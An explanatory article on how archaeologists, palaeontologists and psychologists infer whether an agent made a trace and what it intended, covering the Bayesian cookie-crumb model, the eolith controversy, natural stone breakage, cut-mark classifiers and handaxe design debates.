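# What historical sciences teach about inferring intentions from physical traces

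## How does anyone get from a trace to an intention?

The historical sciences study particular past events that nobody can rerun. They include archaeology, palaeontology, evolutionary biology and much of forensic science, and all of them work from traces. A trace is a surviving remnant of a past event that someone uses as evidence of that event, such as a cut mark on a bone or a line in a computer log. Investigators often want to know only what happened, but sometimes they also want to know what somebody was trying to do. An intention is what an agent meant to bring about by an action, as distinct from what the action happened to cause. It also differs from a function, which is what a thing or trait is for. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped, and no agent intended it. Computer scientists now face a similar problem when they build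 systems that use the state of a room or a record of people's behaviour to infer what those people want.

In 2008 excavators in the Hohle Fels cave in southern Germany found a vulture's wing bone with a V-shaped notch at one end and a set of evenly rounded holes. Researchers later blew into an accurate replica while covering different holes and got recognisable musical notes. The bone is about 40,000 years old, making it one of the oldest known musical instruments. *Traces of Our Past*, by the psychologists Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), opens with this find to illustrate how much people can learn about one another from objects. The replica showed that the bone can be played, but no one observed the person who made it. We infer that somebody shaped it to be played because those holes would be unlikely otherwise.

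### The chain from intention to find

Between what the flute maker wanted and what the excavators picked up there is a chain of stages:

intention → plan → action → trace formed → trace surviving → trace found

Events run from left to right, and the investigator starts at the right-hand end and works back. Suppose someone at home wants a piece of cake. She decides to fetch it from the kitchen and eat it in her room. She walks there and back, dropping crumbs on the hall floor. Nobody sweeps them up, and in the morning her brother notices them. Any of these steps could have failed. She might have changed her mind on the stairs or carried a plate, or her brother might never have looked down.

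Some actions leave no trace even when they succeed. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) gives the example of an upside-down cup. Anyone who lifts the cup and puts it back will probably leave grains on the table if it covers rice, but if it covers a few large rocks, the table may look exactly as it did before.

In 1973, the archaeologist David Clarke called for a theory of the whole chain from what happens before objects enter the ground, through their burial and later disturbance, to retrieval, analysis and interpretation, as Perreault (2023) recounts in a *Guest Editorial* for the journal Antiquity. Clarke was right to include the stages after retrieval, because analysts can add patterns of their own. *Debating Issues of Equifinality in Ungulate Skeletal Part Studies* (Munro and Bar-Oz 2004) describes one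 such case from the study of hoofed animals' bones. Some specialists argue that colleagues who leave fragments of long-bone shafts out of their counts end up with collections that seem to consist mostly of heads and feet. A reader could easily mistake this result for a hunter's choice about what to carry home.

Working back along the chain means answering four questions that everyday talk tends not to separate. Was an agent involved? What did the agent do? What was the immediate aim? What further reason lay behind that aim? In the cake case, the answers might be that a person rather than a pet dropped the crumbs, that she walked from the kitchen to her room, that she was fetching cake, and that she wanted it before her brother could have any. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner use three steps (detecting an agent, reconstructing what happened, and explaining why), and their "why" covers both the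 aim and the reason. Separating the two is useful because crumbs on the way to a bedroom are decent evidence of where someone was going but almost no evidence that she acted out of spite.

### What untrained people can do

People with no training answer some of these questions quickly. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner review evidence that people associate the creation of order with an agent from infancy. People make this inference too readily, but they stop when gravity or some other natural process could have produced the order, and may even lean against an agent. They also use mistakes as a cue. In visual search tasks, they pick out a block tower with small, human-looking errors faster than a perfectly aligned one.

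Children can also work out what was done and what the person had in mind. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020) showed pairs of dressers with different drawers open to 35 children aged four to six, who matched the pattern of open drawers to the searcher's state of mind. Several open drawers, for example, suggest that the searcher didn't know where the object was. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) found in *What happened here?* that children reconstruct actions from indirect evidence, and that when evidence is absent, they consider how hard it would have been to conceal. Similar reasoning applies to designs. In an experiment reported in *From chopped to cooked* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2026), adults looking at a kitchen's layout inferred that its designer meant it for whichever tasks the layout made easier.

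Being good at reasoning about animals or objects does not automatically make one good at reading traces. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for different predators, yet they fail to infer a python from its track or a leopard from a gazelle carcass hanging in a tree, even after seeing the predator and the sign together. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that reading traces may require combining knowledge of what agents do with knowledge of what actions leave behind.

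### Three ways for the inference to go wrong

Equifinality occurs when different processes lead to the same end state, and so to the same trace. *Whodunnit?* (Wu, Brockbank and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of crumbs in the hallway outside a roommate's door. The roommate or the roommate's dog may have carried food in, and the crumbs would look the same either way.

Researchers disagree about how alike two outcomes must be to count as "the same". The systems theorist Ludwig von Bertalanffy introduced the term "equifinality" in 1949. According to Munro and Bar-Oz, the anthropologist Alan Rogers holds that von Bertalanffy meant identical outcomes, whereas most archaeological cases involve outcomes that are merely similar. Better statistics could in principle tell similar outcomes apart, and Rogers worries that the label encourages people to give up. The zooarchaeologist R. Lee Lyman defends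 the looser use because it has pushed researchers to refine their methods. The distinction matters in practice because if two processes leave truly identical traces of one kind, collecting more of that kind won't help, and the investigator has to look for a different kind.

Children allow for something like equifinality when they judge whether one person copied another's design. *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts* (Pesowski, Quy and colleagues, 2020) found that seven- to nine-year-olds inferred copying from two identical designs less often when the design was efficient. Two people are more likely to arrive independently at the same efficient design than at the same inefficient one.

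Taphonomy is the study of what happens to remains between the event that made them and their discovery. Taphonomic bias is a systematic difference between what was produced and what survives and is found. If a family sweeps the kitchen every evening but never moves the sofa, a visitor who mapped the crumbs would conclude that the family eats on the sofa. Every crumb on the map would be real, and more mapping of the same kind would only make the visitor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

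Underdetermination is the failure of the available evidence to decide between rival hypotheses. A parent finds an empty biscuit tin, and both children were home all afternoon. The tin gives no way to choose between them. If a wrapper then turns up under one child's pillow, the question may be settled, which is why this sort of underdetermination counts as local: it concerns one question and new evidence might lift it. (Philosophers disagree about how often such evidence exists to be found.)

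Equifinality concerns causes, taphonomic bias concerns loss, and underdetermination concerns the evidence in hand. A case can be equifinal without being underdetermined. The roommate and the dog leave the same crumbs, but the sound of chewing behind the door would identify the dog. Selective loss can also create equifinality. Ribs and vertebrae carry a lot of meat, but gnawing and weathering easily destroy their low-density bone, while foot bones are dense and carry little meat. A site full of foot bones might therefore mean that people took the meaty parts elsewhere, or that the meaty parts were there and their bones perished. Munro and Bar-Oz call this a classic case of equifinality.

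Perreault thinks archaeologists tend to accept an interpretation too readily once it is consistent with the data, when they need evidence that discriminates between plausible competitors. Probability theory makes the difference exact. A hypothesis's prior is its probability before the evidence is considered, and its likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by a rival's, and it is the factor by which the evidence should shift the odds between them. Crumbs in the hall are consistent with the roommate's guilt, but if the dog is equally likely to leave them, the ratio is 1 and the crumbs should not shift the odds between the two.

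### The cookie-crumb model

The simplest formal treatment of the whole inference is a puzzle about cookie crumbs that Lopez-Brau and colleagues devised. A room is a grid of squares with one or more doors, some walls, and three possible goals (A, B and C) in the corners. A pile of crumbs lies on one square. Someone came in through a door and headed for a goal. Which door, and which goal? The model answers with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a prior on evidence:

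p(door, goal | scene) ∝ p(door, goal) × Σ over paths [ p(scene | path) × p(path | door, goal) ]

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". We calculate the right-hand side for every combination of door and goal, then scale the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posteriors, the probabilities after seeing the crumbs.

The term p(door, goal) is the prior, which is the same for every combination of door and goal. The term p(path | door, goal) is a small theory of how agents act. Each step subtracts one unit from the walker's score and reaching the goal adds a reward, so the walker favours short routes. Nearly all the probability goes to the shortest route, or is shared among the shortest routes if several tie. The term p(scene | path) is a theory of how actions leave traces. The walker is equally likely to drop the pile of crumbs at any point on the path,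 so the probability of finding it on a particular square is 1 divided by the length of the path if the path crosses that square, and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody saw which path the walker took, so the formula sums over every path that could explain the crumbs.

Suppose a room has one door, the three goals have equal priors of 1/3, and there is a single shortest path to each. The path to A covers 4 squares and the path to C covers 8. The crumbs lie on both of these paths but not on the path to B. The likelihoods are 1/4 for A, 1/8 for C and 0 for B, so the likelihood ratio of A to C is 2. Multiplying by the priors gives 1/12, 1/24 and 0, and scaling these to add up to 1 gives posteriors of 2/3 for A, 1/3 for C and 0 for B. A is more probable than C because its path has fewer squares where the walker could have dropped the pile, which makes a drop on this particular square more likely.

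Small changes to the set-up change the answer. If A has a second route of 4 squares that avoids the crumbs, a walker heading for A takes the route with crumbs only half the time. The likelihood for A then falls to 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and A and C are equally probable. If instead the room stays as it was but people visit C three times as often as A or B, the priors become 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and the posteriors are 2/5 for A and 3/5 for C. The crumbs are still twice as likely if the walker was heading for A, but C is now the better guess.

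In Experiment 1, 40 participants in the United States looked at 23 such room layouts and used sliders to rate how likely each goal and each door was. Their average judgments correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. People were also unsure about the same rooms for which the model's predictions were uncertain. For comparison, Lopez-Brau and colleagues built a statistical model that used only surface features, such as the distances from the crumbs to the goals and doors. Its correlation was only 0.49, even though they had trained it on the participants' answers.

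In Experiment 2, another 40 people drew the path they thought the walker had taken. Each person drew one path per room. Across people, the share of paths ending at each goal or starting from each door correlated at 0.89 with the judgments from Experiment 1, which fits the idea that people imagine particular routes when they judge. Experiment 3 put two piles of crumbs in each of 15 rooms and asked whether one person or two had been there. Agreement with the model fell to 0.76, with a wide margin of error (0.43 to 0.91). The match was weakest in rooms where the evidence only moderately favored one answer, so people had to weigh the two explanations with some precision.

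These correlations measure agreement between a model and people. No one had actually crossed the rooms, so neither could be right or wrong about what happened. Lopez-Brau and colleagues note that psychologists who study what people infer about a stranger's personality from a desk or bedroom distinguish how observers use a cue from whether the cue is valid. Wu and colleagues ran a related task that did have a right answer. Ninety participants judged which of two housemates had fetched a snack or watched television, using sights, sounds or both. On a scale where 50 is complete uncertainty and 100 is full confidence in the right person, they averaged about 61 with one kind of evidence and about 69 with both. Some scenarios were ambiguous by design, so nobody could have scored 100. Still, a simulation model in the same family tracked their accuracy from case to case with a correlation of 0.87.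 People can therefore reason much as a good model does and still be fairly unsure, or wrong, about what happened.

### What the puzzle supplied

The experimenters in the crumb task gave participants a lot of information that an excavator or a detective would have to find out. They told participants that the walker went directly to one goal, which ruled out wandering, changes of mind and errands with two purposes. Goal B gets a 0 in the worked example because of that assumption. If the walker might have wandered a little, B would be improbable rather than impossible.

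Intentions are harder to infer when the walker expects someone to read the crumbs. Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Leave a trace*, asked 50 people to plan a route to the fridge for an innocent snack and another 50 to plan the theft of a roommate's snack without leaving obvious evidence. The thieves' routes were about two squares longer on average, and the extra distance came on the way back, when crumbs would fall. Separate participants then played detective, and those who knew that the suspects might be covering their tracks gave less certain verdicts. The researchers' model predicts this reaction, though they acknowledge that there could be other explanations. They conclude that people are better at planning deception than at detecting it.

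The task also included the rule for dropping crumbs. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to find out what traces an action leaves. Archaeologists do this with actualistic studies, which are observations or experiments in the present, where the cause is known. For instance, they have recorded what carnivores, trampling and running water each do to bones.

In the chain, p(scene | path) has to cover a trace's formation, survival and discovery, and the puzzle also treats the last two as certain. Suppose instead that someone had swept 3 of the 4 squares on the way to A and 2 of the 8 on the way to C, and that the floor is now bare. A visit to A would leave a bare floor with probability 3/4, and a visit to C with probability 1/4. For someone who knows about the sweeping and knows that one of these visits took place, the bare floor is therefore three-to-one evidence for A. Someone who knew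 neither would probably conclude that nobody had come in. Excavators seldom have a record of such losses. Perreault describes their evidence as "heavily fragmented, incomplete, mixed and distorted". Mixing is a separate problem, because it means that traces left by many people are found together.

Participants did not have to answer the first of the four questions, because they already knew that a person had been in the room and had left the crumbs. Lopez-Brau and colleagues say that their experiments leave open how people recognise that a scene contains traces of anyone's behaviour.

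## How can one tell that an agent made the trace?

Unlike the participants in the crumb experiments, archaeologists looking for the oldest stone tools can't assume that an agent made the trace, because rivers, frost and rockfalls also break stone and did so long before anyone made tools. A dispute over English flints, from about 1880 to 1930, showed how badly collectors can misjudge what broke a stone.

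### The eolith controversy

Eoliths ("dawn stones") are flints with rough chipping along their edges, which their collectors believed were the first human tools, older and cruder than handaxes. Benjamin Harrison, a grocer and amateur prehistorian from Ightham in Kent, found them in deposits on high ground that were then assigned to the Pliocene, an epoch that ended about 2.6 million years ago. The geologist Joseph Prestwich supported Harrison and read a paper on the flints to the Anthropological Institute in London in June 1891. Supporters sorted eoliths into types by their supposed use. Ellen and Muthana, who have studied the collectors' reasoning, quote a sceptic of 1921 who thought it absurd that such an early creature should have needed "a tool box of 17 different sorts of specialised implements".

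The case for eoliths rested on their resemblance to tools. Chips ran along one edge, as they do on a scraper, and it was hard to see how natural forces could have made such a regular pattern. In 1905 the geologist Samuel Hazzledine Warren proposed in the Institute's journal that flints press and grind against one another when gravels settle, which chips their edges. Reports from France around the same time described similar chipping on flints that had been through machinery near Mantes. Warren persuaded few people at first. He put his case to the Institute that December, and an ally of Harrison's reported that only one of about ten speakers supported him.

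Warren's later essay *The Study of Flint Flaking* explained why natural chipping can look systematic. A flint with one flat face and one rounded face chips most easily from the flat face up the sides, as anyone can confirm by dropping pebbles on it. Aimless knocks and pressure therefore keep producing the same few shapes, including notches, points and scraper-like edges. To show that this happens in nature, Warren looked for stones still touching underground, one of them chipped and all the chips still in place, because a toolmaker would hardly have left them like that. One of his best examples was a pair of flints from a burial mound at Niton on the Isle of Wight. They lay together in a lump of clay, and a flake still in position on top had an edge like a well-made scraper's.

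In 1939 Alfred Barnes, who had earlier defended eoliths against Warren, proposed a numerical test in American Anthropologist. He measured the angle between each flake scar and the platform, the surface that took the blow. Someone striking flakes from a hand-held stone generally needs an angle below 90°, whereas natural forces strike or press at all sorts of angles. Barnes accepted a collection as human work if no more than 25% of its angles were 90° or more, and collections of eoliths exceeded that limit.

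Barnes improved on earlier practice by judging collections instead of single stones. Warren measured the edge of the Niton flake at 70° to 85°, so on its own that natural piece would have looked human-made. But the test has exceptions in both directions. Genuine tools may fail it, because people who rest a stone on an anvil and hit it from above can produce many steep angles. Natural stones may also pass. *Antarctica as a ‘natural laboratory’* (Eren, Bebber and colleagues, 2023) lists platform angles among the features that natural breakage and toolmaking share. A collector who throws away the steep-edged pieces can also easily make an ordinary gravel pass by accident.

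Peacock's 1991 study of flakes from Kirmington in Humberside, which Ellen and Muthana summarise, avoided both weaknesses. Peacock compared many features at once, including scratches, rolling and the arrangement of earlier flake scars. He compared the flakes with material from two accepted archaeological sites and with a random sample of 50 eoliths, which by then served as examples of natural breakage. Peacock made a strong case that some of the Kirmington flakes were artefacts.

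### How collecting creates tools

The way flints are sampled matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that natural forces make 1 flint in 10,000 look convincingly worked. A gravel bed with a million flints would then contain about 100 convincing "tools", even if nobody ever made a tool there. If a collector took only those 100, every piece in the collection would look worked.

Natural processes would produce only about one such flint in 10,000, but the collector chose these from a million stones. A bed of that size would almost certainly contain enough of them to fill the cabinet with or without toolmakers, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the full cabinet is hardly evidence of toolmaking.

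The same bed could supply good evidence if someone counted everything in it. Chance alone would make the number of natural look-alikes vary by about 10 either side of 100. If toolmakers had added 100 real tools, the total of about 200 would stand out, though nobody could tell from the count which 100 were real. To make this comparison, the collector has to record the total number of flints, and someone has to find out how often natural processes produce look-alikes from that kind of stone in that kind of place, because neither number can be worked out from a cabinet of fine specimens.

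Selection also distorts comparisons between the best eoliths and the best proven natural flakes. Few flints have been proven natural. If there were 500 of them, and natural flints again looked convincingly worked at a rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance that none of the 500 did. Because eoliths vastly outnumbered proven natural flakes, Warren wasn't impressed that a few eoliths looked more convincingly worked than any of those flakes. He compared the range of forms in each group instead.

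Experience does not reliably correct the error either. Warren gave mechanically crushed flints an artificial shine, showed them to experienced archaeologists, and found that the shine affected their judgement. Ellen and Muthana asked volunteers to sort natural flints from the Kentish eolith deposits, along with museum specimens labelled as eoliths. The volunteers tended to select by form, and their cultural experience influenced the patterns they saw. People looking for tools in a gravel pit sort flints in much the same way, but with a stronger wish to find something.

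Researchers should therefore compare a find with a whole sample of what nature and other animals produce, never with selected pieces, but this has turned out to be difficult.

### Sharp stone without toolmakers

Archaeologists need a null model, a description of the broken stone that a place would contain if no toolmaker had ever been there. Experiments provide only part of one. Eren and colleagues point out that an experiment can show that trampling animals are able to make flakes, but not how often they did. Experiments are also short compared with the centuries that natural processes have had, and it is unclear how anyone could convincingly imitate a glacier. Collecting natural stone outdoors is circular in most of the world, because an expert would first have to judge which broken stones were natural, and the null model is supposed to replace that judgement.

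They got around this problem by using rocks from Antarctica, where no prehistoric primate ever lived. They searched the catalogue of an Ohio repository that holds nearly 59,000 rocks, most from polar regions, and requested kinds of stone that toolmakers favour. Several dozen could easily have passed for tools. The team published 14, leaving out pieces with possible marks from a geologist's hammer. The 14 include large flakes, cores (the blocks from which flakes come) and bifaces (stones flaked on both faces).

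These 14 pieces were also selected, so they show that look-alikes exist but not how common they are. The collectors recorded little about exactly where each rock lay or what had broken it. Eren and colleagues offer the pieces only as a proof of concept. They expect the full null model, which would record how many such stones occur in each setting and rock type, to take years and possibly decades. For now, the specimens weaken claims that depend on appearance alone. At Chiquihuite Cave in Mexico, for example, excavators reported stone tools from around the height of the last ice age, and one proposed core closely resembles an Antarctic rock. A finished null model might also strengthen some disputed claims, if their stones differed from the natural ones.

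In *What can lithics tell us about hominin technology's 'primordial soup'* (2025), Eren, Lycett and colleagues argued that naturally sharp stone is much more common than archaeologists tend to assume. In one experiment they review, two elephants walked 50 times over a pit of 4,300 pebbles and cobbles and produced 94 flakes longer than a centimetre. In another, frost shattered 1 of 400 stones on a cold mountainside in five years, a low rate that could still break many stones over thousands of years. In the dry river beds of Oman, members of the team saw thousands of sharp flakes that had split naturally from flint cobbles.

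Eren and colleagues list the features that natural and deliberate breakage share, including most of what a beginner would look for. Both can leave a bulb of percussion, the swelling just below the point of impact. Both can also produce sharp edges, regular chipping along an edge and a pattern of scars that looks planned. Even the size of the pieces and their arrangement on the ground can be similar.

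Monkeys add another difficulty because they can accidentally make flakes like those found at early tool sites. Long-tailed macaques in Thailand crack oil palm nuts by placing them on a flat stone and hitting them with another. They often miss, and the stones break. Scientific American's *What Stone-Wielding Macaques Can Tell Us about Early Human Tool Use* reports that Lydia Luncz, Tomos Proffitt and colleagues collected more than 1,100 pieces of this stone. They found the flakes very similar to those from some of the oldest known tool sites in East Africa, which are between 3.3 and 1.5 million years old. Capuchin monkeys in Serra da Capivara National Park in Brazil make such flakes too.

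Two of the four questions from the previous section have different answers for the macaque flakes. An agent was certainly involved, and it was using a tool, but its aim was to eat a nut. The flakes are a by-product in which the monkeys show no interest. A null model for early tools therefore has to include animals that break stone while trying to do something else. In Serra da Capivara it also has to include natural breakage, because Proffitt has recorded quartzite cobbles there that were flaked by other cobbles falling on them from a cliff. Archaeologists have claimed to find very early human tools in the same area, so they need to distinguish flakes made by humans, monkeys and falling rocks.

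### What the surroundings add

If shape can't settle whether someone shaped a stone, the circumstances of the find may. The first question is whether the stone could have broken naturally at the site. Cliffs, waterfalls, surf, steep mountain streams and glaciers can all break stone. A sharp flake found in fine silt, far from any of these, has fewer possible natural causes than one found in a gravel bed. The setting isn't decisive, though, because natural flakes also turn up among genuine tools. In the deposit that held an early tool collection at Sare-Abururu in Kenya, excavators found a cobble that had split into five sharp fragments, probably after the toolmakers had left.

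A stone's raw material can be stronger evidence. Chemical analysis can often match a stone to its source, and if that source is many kilometres away, with no river or glacier that could have carried the stone, somebody probably brought it. This doesn't show that anyone shaped the stone, because a hominin (a human or an extinct relative of humans) may have picked it up already sharp.

Archaeologists also try to refit flakes to the core they came from, which can show the order of the blows and whether the pieces have moved since. A refitted set shows that the stone broke on the spot, but doesn't by itself show that a person broke it. In another experiment reviewed by Eren, Lycett and colleagues, three donkeys and a mare broke flint and quartzite with their hooves, and the experimenters could refit all the pieces. Many of the Omani flakes also fitted back onto their cobbles. Refitted pieces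 would show that a person broke the stone only if they revealed a sequence of blows that hooves and frost rarely produce.

Use wear, the damage an edge picks up from cutting or scraping, comes closest to showing an agent's purpose. The macaques don't use their flakes for anything, whereas some flakes from Nyayanga in Kenya, between 3 and 2.6 million years old, have damage from cutting. Excavators there also found cut marks on hippopotamus bones. The two finds support each other, because natural forces would be unlikely to produce both knife-like wear on the flakes and butchery-like marks on the bones. Crushing visible to the naked eye is much weaker evidence, since the natural flake from Niton had about as much along its edge as a prehistoric scraper might get from use.

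Use wear is evidence that an object was used, even if nobody made it. Eren, Lycett and colleagues suggest that hominins cut things with naturally sharp stones first and only later learned to make their own. If they are right, the earliest cutting tools have natural shapes, and no test of flaking will identify them. Archaeologists would have to look for the tools' effects on other things, such as bone.

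### Cuts, bites and trampling

Marks on bone pose the same problem. In the early 1980s researchers identified butchery by grooves with a V-shaped cross-section and fine parallel scratches inside. Others soon found that trampling in gritty sediment can leave similar grooves, and later work found that crocodiles and vultures can too. Marks on 3.4-million-year-old bones from Dikika in Ethiopia may be the oldest evidence of hominins eating meat, depending on whether they came from butchery.

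Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano (2018), in *Distinguishing butchery cut marks from crocodile bite marks through machine learning methods*, argued that these marks look alike only to someone who considers one or two features at a time. They described 633 marks of known origin (351 cuts made with stone flakes, 224 trampling marks and 58 crocodile tooth marks) by 17 features each. They then trained eight kinds of classifier, programs that learn from labelled examples how to categorize new ones. All eight labelled more than 96% of the test marks correctly, and five got every one right. When the classifiers used only features of the mark itself, and none of the rest of the bone, the best five still labelled more than 99% correctly.

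Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano warned that this accuracy might not carry over to fossils. Each of their experimental bones had been through only one process. A fossil may have been butchered, chewed and then trampled, and no experiments had shown what such a sequence does to the marks.

Critics found a problem in how the classifiers were tested, a step that came before the fossils were analyzed. To get more data, the researchers had expanded their set of 633 marks to 10,000 by drawing from it repeatedly at random, so that each mark appeared about 16 times. They then used 70% of the expanded set for training and 30% for testing. Calder, Coil and colleagues (2022), in *Use and Misuse of Machine Learning in Anthropology*, calculated that fewer than 6 of the 633 marks would have had all their copies on one side of the split, so nearly every mark used for testing had also been used for training.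 McPherron, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning, bootstrapping, null models*, showed that the procedure can give almost perfect scores on scrambled data that contain no information.

A milder version of this fault affects work on broken bones. *Machine learning applications in archaeological practices* (2025) criticises a study that split its data by fracture surface. One fragment may have as many as six of these surfaces, so surfaces from the same bone could end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier could score well by recognising the bone.

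In *On bootstrapping, data overfitting and crocodiles*, Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano (2025) replied that the copying had made no real difference, since their classifiers still scored 90% to 98% without it. They attributed this to redundancy in the original data, in which the 633 marks had only 116 distinct descriptions. This answers part of the criticism, but it also means that most marks in any test set probably have an exact match in the training set. A high score therefore shows that the classifier can recognise marks from these experiments, but not how well it would do with other butchers, tools and crocodiles.

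*A comparative bone surface modification database* (Keevil, Pelissero and colleagues, 2026) then examined the code published with the reply. One analysis had reported 100% accuracy for all 1,000 of its models. The correct label for each mark had accidentally been left among the features, so the models had access to the answer. Without the label, accuracy fell to about 85%.

Classifiers that work from photographs have had similar trouble. In *Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision Is Not Yet the Answer to Taphonomic Equifinality*, Courtenay, Vanderesse and colleagues (2024) retested three published image sets and found that the classifiers did worse on new data than earlier studies had suggested. They also judged the quality of all three image sets to be poor. A reply, *Reassessing Deep Learning (and Meta-Learning) Computer Vision as an efficient method*, objects that the retest left too little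 data for training.

Keevil and colleagues also built a broader comparison sample of 946 marks from stone-tool butchery, a cutting machine, hammerstones, zoo and wild carnivores, and cattle driven over bones in a corral. They scanned each mark in three dimensions and took 12 measurements. Their two main models sorted the marks into four types (cuts, hammerstone marks, tooth marks and trampling) with 76% and 74% accuracy. Guessing would give 25%, and a score of 100% would be much harder to believe.

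Their published counts also show how strongly a "cut" label supports the conclusion that a mark is a cut. The better model gave that label to 78% of the real cuts, 8% of the crocodile marks and 30% of the trampling marks. The label's likelihood ratio is therefore about 10 for cuts over crocodile marks, but only about 2.6 for cuts over trampling marks. If trampling marks outnumbered cuts ten to one at a site, a mark labeled "cut" would still be trampling about four times out of five.

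The model also did worse than its average on cuts made with unmodified stones, which matters for the oldest sites. The sample included 22 such cuts, all made by one butcher, and the model labelled 16 of them as tooth marks. The researchers who reported the Dikika bones suggested that hominins there might have used such stones. If so, this model would probably miss much of the butchery it was meant to detect. That conclusion rests on only 22 marks from one butcher, and more experiments with naturally sharp stones could test it.

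Because single marks are so ambiguous, both sides in the crocodile dispute also appeal to context. The palaeoanthropologist Yonatan Sahle and colleagues studied an Ethiopian bone whose marks, taken alone, would suggest a stone tool. But Earth Magazine's *Nothing is clear about who left marks on ancient bones* reports that the hominin fossils the team collected came from former waterside sites, with crocodile fossils in the same layers, so crocodiles are a serious alternative explanation.

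Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano use context to argue that crocodiles were not the main source of the marks on bones from FLK Zinj, a site about 1.8 million years old at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. Crocodile teeth have a ridge that leaves a distinctive mark, and in feeding studies at least 75% of the bones with crocodile tooth marks had one. None of the bones at FLK Zinj does. If crocodiles had bitten just five of them, and each bone independently had a 75% chance of showing the ridge mark, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 1,000. The argument is strong because it compares a whole collection with what crocodiles usually leave, but ruling out trampling would require a separate comparison.

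## If an object looks designed, was its form intended?

Handaxes are the best-known tools of the Acheulean stone-tool tradition. A typical one is more than 10 centimetres long and flaked on both faces, with two sharp edges that meet at a tip. Falling rocks and nut-cracking monkeys can produce stray sharp flakes, but they could hardly produce dozens of handaxes in one place, so somebody made them. Archaeologists disagree about whether the makers intended that shape or whether it was a by-product of making something else they wanted, such as a sharp edge.

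### The case for a shape in the maker's mind

Many handaxes are nearly symmetrical, both face-on and edge-on. Hominins made them in Africa, Europe and much of Asia from about 1.95 million years ago until possibly 200,000 to 100,000 years ago, according to *The earliest elephant-bone tool from Europe* (2026). Most archaeologists conclude that the makers intended this shape. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* (2023) states this view strongly, crediting the makers with a "mental template" of the finished form and with plans they could adjust if a flake came off larger than expected.

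The archaeologist Thomas Wynn set out the reasoning in 1995, in a passage that Ferar, Moos and colleagues (2026) quote in *Stone tool shaping without direct cultural transmission*. He argued that since function, raw material and flaking procedure do not seem to determine the tools' shape, the makers must have passed the idea of it to one another. This argument by elimination works only if all three causes can be excluded, and researchers have since tested each one.

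### Finished or just abandoned

Archaeologists find a stone in the last state it reached, which may not be the state anyone wanted. Assuming that someone intended this final form is the mistake named in the title of Davidson's *The Finished Artefact Fallacy* (2002). The stone may be a core that someone struck flakes from until it was no longer useful, and the flakes may have been what they wanted. Hawks, in *Why did the ancients make gigantic handaxes*, suggests that one person could have carried a large handaxe as a supply of flakes for a whole group.

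A stone may also be a worn-out tool. *Dibble's Reduction Thesis* (Shott 2024) recounts how Harold Dibble showed that resharpening systematically changed the size and shape of Middle Palaeolithic tools. Shannon McPherron proposed that resharpening also gradually rounded the tips of handaxes, so a pointed handaxe and an oval one could be the same tool at different ages. Shipton and Clarkson replied that an oval handaxe may take more flaking to make in the first place. Either process would leave rounder handaxes with more stone removed, so we can't use that association to choose between the two explanations.

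*When is a handaxe a planned-axe?* (Clark, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) examined the question on a larger scale, using 1,097 handaxes from Africa, the Levant and western Europe. On average, African handaxes were the most pointed and Levantine ones the most oval. The study found no evidence that resharpening, raw material or the type of starting piece explained the differences between sites and regions. The regional differences were modest, though. A statistical model using only shape assigned 47% of the handaxes to the right region, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

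In *Slippery and Billy*, Hiscock (2004) describes watching two Aboriginal elders choose which stone flakes to keep. In 1978 Billy Dempsey and Slippery Morton spent two days making a dozen stone knives with resin handles. Dempsey couldn't easily judge the flakes from the position in which he struck them, so Morton helped identify the good ones. They often argued until one of them gave way. Once, when a blow produced nothing suitable, they went back to a flake they had already thrown away. They brought home 35 flakes, and when it was time to fit the handles, they took some from the top of the pile without looking through them all again.

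Only one of those 35 flakes had retouch, the small chipping along an edge that archaeologists commonly treat as a sign of a finished or resharpened tool. The men had left 12 other retouched flakes behind. Anyone who used retouch to identify the intended products would have picked those 12 rejects and missed 34 of the 35 flakes that the men had kept. Morton and Dempsey certainly intended to make knives, but a flake didn't have to match a fixed pattern. One session with two men can't show how often retouch misleads archaeologists elsewhere, and knives made from flakes are much simpler than handaxes. But the session does show that a toolmaker's choices can depend on argument and convenience, which leave no mark on the stone.

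### Flaking at random

Moore's *The design space of stone flaking* (2011) distinguishes two levels of intention in stoneworking. A stoneworker can intend to remove a single flake, or to combine many flake removals to produce some effect, such as a handaxe. In *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools* (2016), Moore and Perston tested how much of the early record could come from the first level alone.

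Moore, an experienced knapper (a person who shapes stone by striking flakes from it), worked on 29 large cobbles and 30 flakes big enough to serve as starting pieces. Before each blow, he numbered every platform (a place on the edge where he could strike). A random number generator picked one, and he removed the largest flake he could from that spot. He continued until a cobble weighed less than 400 grams or a starting flake less than 25 grams. He could not work towards a shape because he never knew where the next blow would fall. Every blow gave the stone a new form, so the 59 stones yielded 1,115 forms.

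All 59 stones had edges flaked on both faces within 12 blows. Perston classified the cores using a scheme that the archaeologist Glynn Isaac had devised for Olorgesailie, an Acheulean site in Kenya. Of the 1,115 forms, 56 (5%), from 26 of the stones, were long and flat enough to count as handaxes. Some cobbles became "choppers", with a flaked edge opposite a smooth, rounded back that looks made for the hand.

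Another 18 blows (1.6%), on 11 stones, removed a flake that looked planned. In the Levallois method, which appears in Africa between about 500,000 and 250,000 years ago, a knapper shapes one face of a core so that a single blow will remove a flake of a chosen form. Some researchers regard the method as evidence of an advanced form of working memory. Moore's random blows sometimes prepared a face in a similar way, though never before the tenth blow.

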